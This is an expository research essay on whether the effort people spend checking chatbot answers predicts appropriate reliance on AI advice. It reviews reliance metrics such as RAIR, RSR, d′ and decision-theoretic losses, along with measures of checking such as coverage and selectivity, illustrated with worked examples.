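# Whether effort spent checking AI output predicts appropriate reliance on it

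## What the question asks and why effort and success can differ

Chatbots sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Users are often told to check the output, and many say they do. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes. Researchers use "reliance" to mean whether a person acts on what an AI system produces. The common assumption that people who check more rely on AI better is plausible, but a person can check a good deal and still go wrong.

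In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers had arranged for the chatbot to be wrong on half of the questions each person saw. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer is Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries also placed Venezuela above Colombia when the researchers looked. A hypothetical participant might open that entry, then a page that describes Venezuela's forests without ranking countries, then a page that gives a figure for Colombia's plants but none for Venezuela's. Nothing on these pages seems to contradict the chatbot, so the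 participant submits Venezuela. The participant has opened three sources and given the same wrong answer as someone who accepted the chatbot's answer without checking.

### Following advice and following it appropriately

AI advice is any output a person could act on, here the word "Venezuela" and the sentences and links around it. Checking is whatever the person does to find out if the advice is right, and checking effort is how much work they put into it, which a study may record as time, sources opened, steps taken or the person's own account. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that it takes both. A person who never believes a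 chatbot avoids overreliance but also rejects its correct advice.

Following advice also differs from trusting its source. Trust is an attitude, and a person may follow a system they distrust because they have nothing better. A high rate of agreement with a system isn't enough to show appropriate reliance either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people who accept everything from a very accurate system will score well while merely complying with it. The review adopts a definition from earlier work, in which appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and then acting on the difference. The Venezuela participant failed to tell the two apart.

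Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when a person who was initially right adopts wrong advice. Two common ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), also depend on the person's initial answer. Under this definition, we can't tell whether the Venezuela participant overrelied, because the participant saw the chatbot's answer before committing to one. The broader definition suits ordinary chatbot use, where people seldom write down their own answer before they ask. Under that definition, though, a participant who rejects Venezuela and picks another wrong country avoids overreliance but still gets the question wrong.

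*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a deeper objection. It argues against grading reliance by how the advice turned out, since the person could not have known that in advance. It proposes grading the strategy instead, so that people rely appropriately if they defer to the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. On this view, someone who knows no botany and accepts "Venezuela" from a chatbot with a good record in geography has behaved sensibly, even if the answer is wrong. That seems right to me for a single decision. But a check is an attempt to learn something about the particular case beyond the chatbot's average record. If checking works, people should accept more right answers and refuse more wrong ones over a run of decisions, so grading by outcome is the natural way to find out whether it does.

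### From output to decision

Several steps separate a chatbot's answer from a person's decision, and measures of effort capture only some of them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people deal with false output from systems such as a company's service chatbot. They distinguish skepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (comparing it with one or more other sources) and reliance (whether the response affects the decision). They also separate attempting verification from detecting the error, because a person can do the first without the second.

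That gives a chain of four steps, in which the person notices that a check may be needed, makes the check, recognises the error, and acts on it. Blanchard and colleagues focus on errors, so they count a verification as successful when it catches one. A check on a right answer can also succeed, if it leaves the person knowing that the answer is right.

The Venezuela participant got through the first two links, since something prompted a search and the participant carried it out. The third link failed because one page supported the error and the other two lacked the comparison that would have exposed it. Yazan and colleagues suspect that this is common. They found that participants mostly checked whether sources agreed, that the chatbot's answer was usually the first source they saw, and that a single page agreeing with it seemed to satisfy them.

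The chain can also break at its start, if a person never doubts the output. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. The researchers warn that this trigger fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. "Venezuela" is such an error, because a large tropical country is a believable runner-up. Blanchard and colleagues describe another source of doubt: a person knows that a type of content, such as numbers or citations, is error-prone and checks it however plausible it looks. They found no study that had varied the type of content to test this.

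Some people may check AI output without anything prompting them to. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, of whom 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and found a correlation of .01 between trusting the chatbot and checking it. This result is tentative because the survey measured trust and checking with one item each, and the sample was largely young people in technical fields. The correlation also moved to −.12 when Pyae dropped five people who had given the same response to every item. Still, if many users check out of habit, extensive checking is little evidence that a person had spotted a problem.

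People who doubt a chatbot's answer and work to check it can still rely on it too much if they check by asking the chatbot itself. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the typing, clicks and pauses of 77 people working with a chatbot whose answers contained planted falsehoods. One task was to rank survival items by importance, in scenarios that included being stranded on the moon. Nine participants paused for a long time, then typed and deleted in bouts as they put follow-up questions to the chatbot ("But there is no air on the moon?"). This pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance, and the researchers describe it as monitoring one's own thinking without controlling it. One participant argued with the chatbot over a disagreement and came away convinced. This is a hard case,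 because the researchers had set the chatbot to stand by its false statements. They also inferred the doubt from pauses and from what participants wrote afterwards.

People may notice that something is wrong without identifying what it is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people supervising AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. In three trials with the cooking game Overcooked, participants noticed an unexpected result and went back through the record but did not find the first mistake. The agent had kept acting, and they had expected it to correct the problem itself.

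The last step, from finding a conflict between sources to choosing an answer, is the hardest to observe. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with a warm, emoji-laden style and the rest a neutral one. Warmth did not predict whether people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = .03). The researchers suggest that participants who met conflicting sources sided with the friendly one. This is a conjecture, because they did not record what participants read on the pages they opened. The warm style also had no reliable effect on how many people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong. If the researchers are correct, though, two people could make the same check, find the same conflict and decide differently because of the chatbot's tone.

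Some invented figures show what follows for anyone who counts checks. Suppose that 80% of people who see a wrong answer notice that it may need checking, 80% of those check it, half of the checkers recognise the error, and 90% of those act on it. Multiplying the four gives about 29% who reject the wrong answer because they checked. If everyone who noticed went on to check, the figure would rise to 36%. If instead the amount of checking stayed the same and recognition improved from 50% to 80%, it would reach 46%. A count of checks would register the smaller gain and miss the larger one. (The sum leaves out people who refuse an answer without checking it, which Blanchard and colleagues note also happens.)

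Checking can also lead people to reject correct advice. Roughly half of Yazan's participants got the correct answer, "Colombia", from the chatbot. The same Wikipedia entry was evidence against that answer, so anyone who opened it and switched to Venezuela would have made a mistake because they checked. Effort that fails to correct overreliance in one person can therefore produce underreliance in another.

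Few studies observe enough of the chain to show where it breaks. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six also examine verification, two others also examine skepticism, and ten examine reliance alone. The table has a single column for verification, so it doesn't separate attempts from successes. Blanchard and colleagues also note that experiments more often try to change skepticism and verification than measure them. If an experiment adds source links and fewer people then accept wrong answers, they may have doubted more, opened more sources, better understood the sources they opened, or simply grown wary of everything. A measure of the final decision cannot distinguish these explanations, and each would call for a different next step.

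### Who needs the answer

Researchers need to distinguish effort from success because behavioural logs are easy to collect and look objective. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for evaluating tools that help people verify claims, lists searches and opened sources as measures of behaviour, time on task as a measure of effort, and accuracy as a separate outcome. Readers can easily lose this distinction when a paper reports that a new interface raised "engagement". Blanchard and colleagues recommend behavioural traces because they show skepticism and verification more directly than the final answer does. This is reasonable as long as evidence that someone tried to check a claim isn't treated as evidence that they succeeded.

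Designers face the question when they add friction, meaning anything that slows a person down before they accept an output. Liu and colleagues suggest several forms, including limits on scrolling speed when someone skims and copies in bulk. Friction will very probably increase the time people spend, but it is less certain to improve their judgement. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo and colleagues with 400 participants. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a format that made people work out the answer themselves all reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

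Organisations have a legal reason to care about this question. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, sets out when a decision about a person counts as automated decision-making (ADM), which brings extra safeguards. Human involvement takes a decision out of that category only if it is active and "not just a token gesture", and the organisation should keep a record of it. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Organisations that have to keep these records may log whatever is easiest to log.

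In *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings on recruitment software, the ICO describes a hiring manager who was told in training to review every candidate's score but concentrated on those the tool had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked on each one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors look at review times and at how often reviewers reject or correct AI output. It adds that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight, and that someone also has to read individual cases.

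### The question in a form a study can test

Among people facing the same AI output, do those who check more end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice more often?

The question compares people who see the same output because people check odd-looking or difficult answers more. Comparing across different outputs would mix the effect of checking with the effect of whatever prompted it. Even when the output is the same, people who check more may differ in knowledge or caution from those who check less, so finding that effort predicts appropriate reliance would not show that checking causes it.

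A study also has to measure both how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. In another invented example, light checkers follow 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while heavy checkers follow 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Measuring only wrong answers would suggest that checking cuts overreliance by a third. But the gap between right and wrong answers is 30 percentage points in both groups, so the heavy checkers are only harder to persuade. For effort to predict appropriate reliance, that gap has to widen as people check more.

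## Measuring whether reliance was appropriate

A researcher can compare how often people follow right and wrong advice using an answer key and each person's final answer. These don't show whether the advice changed the answer, because the person may already have had the same answer in mind. Most experiments therefore have people answer both before and after seeing the advice.

### The two-stage design

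In the two-stage design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces the design to research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision after an "advisor" offers an opinion. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer in stages like this.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two scores that researchers now most often use with this design. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right about 86% of the time,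 so a random set of 16 reviews would have included only about two of its errors. The researchers instead chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that unless people answer before seeing the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they weighed the advice and accepted it or already agreed with it. They also see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone into an error and advice that repeats an error the person had already made.

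The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues score only the four in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

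RAIR = (first wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (first wrong, AI right)

RSR = (first right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first right, AI wrong)

Suppose someone answers a set of questions, then sees the AI's answers and can change their own. On 30 questions the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the person switches to the right answer on 24, so their relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 24/30, or 0.8. On 20 questions the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer on 12, so their relative self-reliance (RSR) is 12/20, or 0.6. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

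In the hotel experiment, highlighting raised RAIR from about 30% to 39% (p = .05), while RSR changed little, from 72% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlighting didn't simply make people more compliant, since that would also have lowered RSR. This inference requires both scores, though the evidence for the gain in RAIR is borderline.

Neither score has a value at which reliance counts as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues instead count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Their participants didn't meet that standard, because they were no more accurate with the AI than without it.

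### Other scores for the same decisions

Comparing RAIR and RSR with the alternatives also requires the other 50 questions in the example. Suppose that the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 20 of them and are the same wrong answer on the other 30, and that the person never changes an answer that matches the AI's. The person then finishes with 56 right answers, compared with 40 alone and 50 for the AI.

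| Score | This person | Always follows | Never follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Switch fraction | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final accuracy | 56% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 88% | 100% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 24% | 0% | 40% |
| RAIR | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) | 2 | 1 | undefined |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Neither needs an answer key, so a company can use them to measure how much its staff rely on a tool, but it can learn very little from them about whether that reliance is appropriate. In the table, even the person who completely ignores the AI agrees with it half the time.

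*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) had 249 people answer logic questions in two stages, then compared those who had underestimated their own score with those who had judged it accurately. The two groups agreed with the AI (0.70 and 0.69) and switched to its answer (0.50 and 0.53) about equally often. But RSR, the share of cases in which people kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, was 0.67 for the underestimators and 0.41 for the accurate group. Agreement is also a poor stand-in for checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's uncertainty, and the version that produced the most agreement was not the one that produced the least verification.

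Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right requires an answer key but not the person's initial answer, so it suits experiments like the one by Yazan and colleagues, where people see the chatbot's answer straight away. However, the score also counts coincidental agreement as reliance. In the example, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 38 of 50 questions, which looks like 76% overreliance. But the person started with the same wrong answer on 30 of those questions and switched from a right answer on only eight.

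Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two kinds of case in a single ratio. They divide the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, among cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. In the example, that is 0.8/0.4, or 2. A value of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and a value below 1 means they follow it more often when it is wrong. The ratio is convenient for ranking interfaces, but it doesn't show how often people follow the AI. A person who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice also scores 2, despite rejecting 90% of the right advice.

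These scores assume that a person either follows advice or doesn't. When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the AI's. Someone who first guesses 300 beans in a jar, sees the AI's estimate of 400 and settles on 350 has a weight of 0.5. To turn these weights into a reliance rate, a researcher has to decide how much movement counts as reliance. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, people relied on the AI in 80% of trials if any movement counted, 61% if only moving more than halfway counted, and 33% if only adopting its number almost exactly counted.

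### Telling advice apart and leaning towards it

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates how well a person tells right advice from wrong (sensitivity, written d′) from how readily they accept advice of either kind (the criterion, c). The scores above tend to mix the two. Accepting right advice is a "hit" and accepting wrong advice is a "false alarm". Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, the hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.4, so d′ is about 1.1. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong scores 0, however much advice they accept.

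In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to explain results from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People who first disagreed with an AI that was right adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and accept too little advice overall. The RSR of 80% comes largely from a habit of not changing one's mind, so by itself it would make people's reliance look better than it was.

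The two parts can also change while the headline results stay the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two styles of AI support and argues that designs with equal accuracy and agreement can still differ in how much evidence people want before they accept something.

The choice of score can change what a study of checking appears to find, even when the calculations are correct. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the gaps for light and heavy checkers were equal, which suggested that heavy checking made no difference. But the ratio is 1.5 for light checkers (90% against 60%) and 1.75 for heavy ones (70% against 40%), so heavy checkers seem to rely better. By contrast, d′ is 1.03 for light checkers and 0.78 for heavy ones, so heavy checkers seem to rely worse.

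The scores disagree because they give different weights to rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. If the AI is wrong half the time and both mistakes are equally bad, the gap between how often people accept right and wrong advice is the appropriate measure, and the two groups do equally well. If the AI is right nine times in ten, light checkers treat its advice correctly in 85% of cases and heavy checkers in 69%. A researcher who picks the score after seeing the data could report whichever result they liked.

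### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can produce a contradiction. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, that suggests the person should have followed the AI more. Yet the same data often show that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls overreliance. They also object that the definition treats every misjudgement alike, even when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

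Their alternative defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with a benchmark, an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers as well as possible. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The difference in performance between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add.

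In the worked example, always following the AI gives a baseline of 50 right answers. Someone who could always tell who was right would get 70, made up of the 20 that both had right and all 50 disagreements. The person got 56. The AI was right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, but the person sided with it in 32, so they overrelied slightly. Siding with it in the best possible 32 cases would have given 68 right answers. The person therefore lost two answers by following the AI too often and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a fraction of the 20 answers that combining human and AI judgment could add to the baseline, here 2/20 and 12/20.

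Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had found that explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that people overrelied when they saw explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the study that used law-school admission questions and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from choosing poorly which questions to follow it on.

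This method is the best of those described here for finding out what a checking tool needs to improve. It also needs the most information, including first answers, a payoff for each outcome, and an estimate of what a perfect reasoner could have concluded. The example assumes perfect knowledge of who was right, which gives an upper limit, and Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious one. Checking complicates the estimate because a person who opens sources has evidence that wasn't on the screen, so a fair benchmark would have to include what those sources could have shown.

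### Faults that matter when people check

RSR covers only cases where the person was right to begin with. When a check reveals a mistake that the person and the AI share, neither RAIR nor RSR changes. If the person in the example checks the 30 shared errors and corrects 15 of them, final accuracy rises from 56 to 71, and the person gives the AI's wrong answer on 23 questions instead of 38. RAIR and RSR stay at 0.8 and 0.6. The new total is higher than the "ideal" 70 because the ideal chooser can only pick between the person's first answer and the AI's.

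Schemmer and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong at first, because they saw correcting a shared error as collaboration, not reliance. That is reasonable for a study of advice, but in a study of checking it leaves out some of the most valuable successes, since a person might have made the same believable error as the AI. It also leaves out failures in which both are right at first and the person switches to a wrong answer because of a misleading source. Cabitza and colleagues propose a rival scheme that names all eight outcomes, and they call the corrected shared error "beneficial under-reliance". But their formulas, as given in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), use the same four outcomes as RAIR and RSR.

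Bo and colleagues use a broader RSR that also covers cases where the person and the AI start with different wrong answers. This keeps more data, which mattered in their study because participants first got only 36% of the law-school questions right. But it also gives credit to a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer and keeps their own wrong answer. A successful check would have changed that answer, so the broader score can't distinguish a successful check from no check.

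Individual scores are also noisy. In *Knowing About Knowing*, each batch of six questions contained two with wrong advice, so a person's RSR for a batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and could not be calculated if they had first got both wrong. The standard deviations were about 0.45, close to the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. After a tutorial that showed people their mistakes, mean RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated themselves, and rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among those who had overestimated themselves. The researchers attributed these changes to the tutorial, but some of the movement is probably chance, because they had sorted people partly by their first score, and people with unusually high or low first scores tend to score closer to the average the second time.

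Reliance scores based on only a few opportunities are noisy. If someone has a 60% chance of keeping their own answer each time, their score over four opportunities has a standard error of about 25 percentage points. A study that correlates such scores with minutes spent checking may find no link even when one exists.

Pooling everyone's cases into one score reduces noise, but people who start out wrong more often then count for more in RAIR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* illustrates this with two participants, one who never switches to right advice and one who always does. If each has one chance to switch, the pooled RAIR is 0.5. If the second participant starts out wrong on one more question and switches there too, it rises to 0.67, although neither person treats advice differently. The researchers instead average each person's own score and enter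 50% for anyone who had no opportunities. This keeps everyone in the analysis but gives a made-up middling score to people with no relevant data. A statistical model of the individual decisions, with a term for each person and each question, avoids both problems.

Overall accuracy can hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, as it did with the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested. It can also rise when people have become no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations than without (37.7% against 40.0%, p = .52), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not reliably differ between right and wrong advice. The researchers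 warn against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If a checking tool produced the same pattern, a single accuracy figure would make it look as if the checks were catching errors.

The last problem is that the two-stage design asks people for a first answer, which can change what they do next. Bo and colleagues chose the design partly for this effect, because they expected paid online participants who saw the advice alongside the question to engage less and overrely more than people with a real stake in the answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier findings that people follow wrong advice less often once they have made a decision. In its own experiment, however, explanations that argued directly against the person's first answer led to about as much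 overreliance as ordinary explanations. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction straight away.

None of these experiments shows how giving a first answer affects checking, but there is good reason to expect an effect. Someone who has already answered "Colombia" and then sees the AI answer "Venezuela" knows that at least one answer must be wrong, and can look for a page that compares the two countries. Someone without a first answer may only look for a page about Venezuela's plants. The two-stage design therefore probably makes people check more, and check better, than they do in everyday chatbot use. A researcher can test this by giving half the participants the advice straight away and comparing which pages the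 two groups open. Collecting all the first answers before showing any advice, as in Guo and colleagues' illustration, may weaken this effect, though people will remember some of their answers.

### Choosing a measure when checking is the predictor

The main outcome should be the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, calculated over every case. This measure works whether or not people answer before seeing the advice, and it includes cases where the person and the AI make the same error. Before collecting data, researchers should decide how to weigh following wrong advice against rejecting right advice, based on the AI's accuracy in the setting the study is meant to represent. If a tool is right 90% of the time at work but 50% of the time in the experiment, weighing the two mistakes equally will make suspicion look more useful than it is at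 work.

The researcher should also record whether the final answer was right. If the study collects first answers, RAIR and RSR help to explain the result by showing whether checking helped people accept corrections, resist bad advice, or both. The researcher should estimate both from a model of all the decisions, and separately count the shared errors that people corrected and the shared right answers that they abandoned. The decision-theoretic benchmark is worth the extra work when the next step is to redesign the tool. Agreement and switch fractions can describe how people used the AI, but they shouldn't be the outcome measure. An employer with no answer key will have to create one for at least some cases, for instance by planting known errors.

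## Measuring how much and how well someone checked

A study needs a measure of checking as well as a score for reliance. The available measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. Most record effort, such as minutes spent or pages opened. Coverage and selectivity come closer to showing whether people directed that effort where it could expose an error.

### One log, several rankings

Suppose two people answer the question about plant biodiversity and then see the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela. Person A spends four minutes reading five web pages that all repeat the claim and sending the chatbot two follow-up questions. Person B spends 50 seconds on one page that compares Venezuela with Colombia and puts Colombia ahead. Both say yes when the researcher asks whether they checked the answer.

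| Measure | Person A | Person B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the advice | 240 seconds | 50 seconds | A |
| Time on the first answer | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | (not a check) |
| Relative advice time | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Sources opened | 5 | 1 | A |
| Follow-up questions | 2 | 0 | A |
| Coverage | 0% | 100% | B |
| Says they checked | Yes | Yes | Tie |

A spent nearly five times as long checking as B, but B had higher coverage, which is the share a person opened of the evidence needed to expose the error. The one page B opened was enough to expose it, while nothing A opened could have. A manager who judged them by minutes or clicks would consider A the better checker.

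Relative advice time also ranks B above A, but only because B's 50-second check followed a first answer that took 20 seconds. If B had thought for a minute first, the ratio would drop to 0.8 and A would rank higher, although B's check would be the same.

### What measures of effort record

Researchers usually measure time spent on advice from when the advice appears until the person submits a final answer. That interval can include reading, thinking, typing, waiting for a page to load and unrelated interruptions. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) divides the time people spent on tasks with a chatbot into prompting, waiting for the model's final response, and the remaining time. The remaining time is the closest of the three to checking time, but it includes writing up the answer and excludes any checking between prompts.

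Some material also takes longer to read. Bo and colleagues tested advice that argued for an answer without stating it, and people needed significantly more time to process it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who saw highly aggregated data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that showed it, which may mean that they took less care or only that a summary is quick to read. Kupfer and colleagues treated higher "verification intensity" as a sign of less automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without thinking. If time were the only indicator, a person who took longer would be rated less biased than one who was quicker.

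Taking a long time to decide may also reflect reluctance to change one's mind. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which modelled each decision separately, people who took longer were more likely to stick with their own judgement. This helped them when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

Bo and colleagues adjust for differences between people and questions by using relative advice time, which is the time a person spends on the advice stage divided by the time they spent on their first answer. Slow readers and long questions lengthen both stages, so dividing removes some of their influence. But the ratio depends as much on the time spent on the first answer as on the time spent checking, so anyone who guesses the first answer immediately gets a very high ratio. The measure also works only in a two-stage design. A statistical model of the individual decisions, like the one recommended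 for reliance scores, makes a similar adjustment without dividing by a small number.

Counting the sources a person opened requires a rule for what counts as a visit, because a browser sends many requests for each page. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which uses web-traffic records from household computers, counts only web pages that load or redirect successfully. This rule removes scripts and images, but it also removes document downloads, so if a person checks a figure against a downloaded report, that check is not counted as a visit. Logs can also have gaps. For example, Yazan and colleagues let participants delete addresses from the browser extension's record.

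A page count also treats five copies of one press release as five sources. A researcher can correct for this by grouping pages that draw on the same original and counting the groups. A's five pages might then count as one source.

Follow-up questions go to the same chatbot whose answer is in doubt, so they add independent evidence only if they lead it to a new source. Web-traffic records can show when someone sent ChatGPT a message, but counting messages gives "make it shorter" the same weight as "are you sure?" and "where does the species figure come from?". A researcher who has the text of the messages can separate requests for evidence and challenges from everything else. Even a challenge can backfire, as it did for the participant who argued with the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' study.

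### Coverage needs a known error

To calculate coverage, a researcher has to know which evidence would expose the error. This is rarely possible on the open web, because nobody can list every page that gives a plant count for Colombia, some pages support the wrong answer, and pages change. Yazan and colleagues, for example, asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment, but it became Guyana afterward when the underlying sources changed.

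An error may also have more than one route to discovery. Suppose that a page comparing the two countries settles the question by itself, and that two separate pages, one with Colombia's figure and one with Venezuela's, also settle it together. Someone who opens only the page on Colombia has none of the first set and half of the second. The researcher should use the higher figure, because it shows how close the person came to having enough:

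Coverage = the largest value, over all sets of evidence that would expose the error, of (items opened from the set ÷ items in the set)

These sets are easiest to know in a closed task with fixed sources. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which operators could verify most of an automated aid's diagnoses from two to four known readings. Each reading appeared only when the operator clicked on it, for ten seconds, so the click log is enough to calculate coverage.

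A researcher could do something similar with a chatbot. For each question, the researcher writes one right and one wrong chatbot answer and collects eight short documents. One document settles the question, two repeat the wrong answer, and five are on topic but leave the question open. Participants see only each document's title until they click on it, and the titles must not give away the answer.

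In a pilot, the researcher shows participants the wrong answer, giving some only the deciding document and others only the remaining seven. If most of the first group reject the answer and most of the second accept it, the researcher has probably identified the right evidence. In the main study, half the participants see the right answer to each question and half see the wrong one. The same document settles the question in both cases, so the researcher can calculate coverage for right answers too.

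Chance inflates coverage in a task like this. Someone who opens five of the eight documents at random has a 62.5% chance of opening the deciding one, compared with 12.5% for someone who opens one. Effort will therefore correlate with coverage even if nobody searches intelligently, so the researcher should compare each person's coverage with what random opening would produce. The correlation is probably weaker on the open web, where the first five search results may all copy the same source.

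A closed task also shows people what evidence exists, unlike a real search, so it probably overstates how much they would find in everyday use. Full coverage makes a successful check possible but doesn't guarantee it, because people can open a document without reading it, or read it without noticing the contradiction.

### Selectivity

Selectivity is how much more a person checks when the AI is wrong than when it is right. We can't measure it from the log above, which covers only one question. Suppose the chatbot is right on the next question, and A again spends four minutes checking while B accepts the answer after ten seconds. A's selectivity is then zero and B's is 40 seconds. A real estimate would need many more than two questions.

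A person who checks every answer thoroughly has zero selectivity but may still catch every error. Selectivity matters most when people don't have time to check everything, which is usually the case at work.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical notes, respondents said they verified 70% of the output on average. The researchers note that experienced users may be concentrating on the passages most likely to contain errors or may have become complacent, and that the survey can't show which.

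Clinicians who check the same share of drafts can differ widely in how many faulty ones they check. Suppose a clinician receives 100 drafts, ten of which contain an error, and checks 70 of them. If the clinician picks drafts at random, the 70 will include about seven of the faulty ones. With perfect judgement, the clinician would check all ten, and with very poor judgement, none. In all three cases, the clinician would truthfully report checking 70% of the drafts.

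To measure selectivity fairly, the researcher has to choose at random which questions get a wrong answer. Otherwise, the chatbot may make more errors on hard questions, and people may also check those answers more. Raees and Papangelis point out that studies of appropriate reliance often don't account for task difficulty.

A single selectivity score also mixes suspicion with persistence. One person might open a page for every answer, stop if it agrees with the chatbot, and open three more if it doesn't. This person checks wrong answers more than right ones, but didn't know which were wrong before starting. Another person might open pages only when an answer looks odd. Researchers can distinguish the two by recording whether a person opened any source separately from how many they opened after the first. A warning label might help the first person, but it would do little for people who start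 checking at the right times and give up too early.

### What people say and what they click

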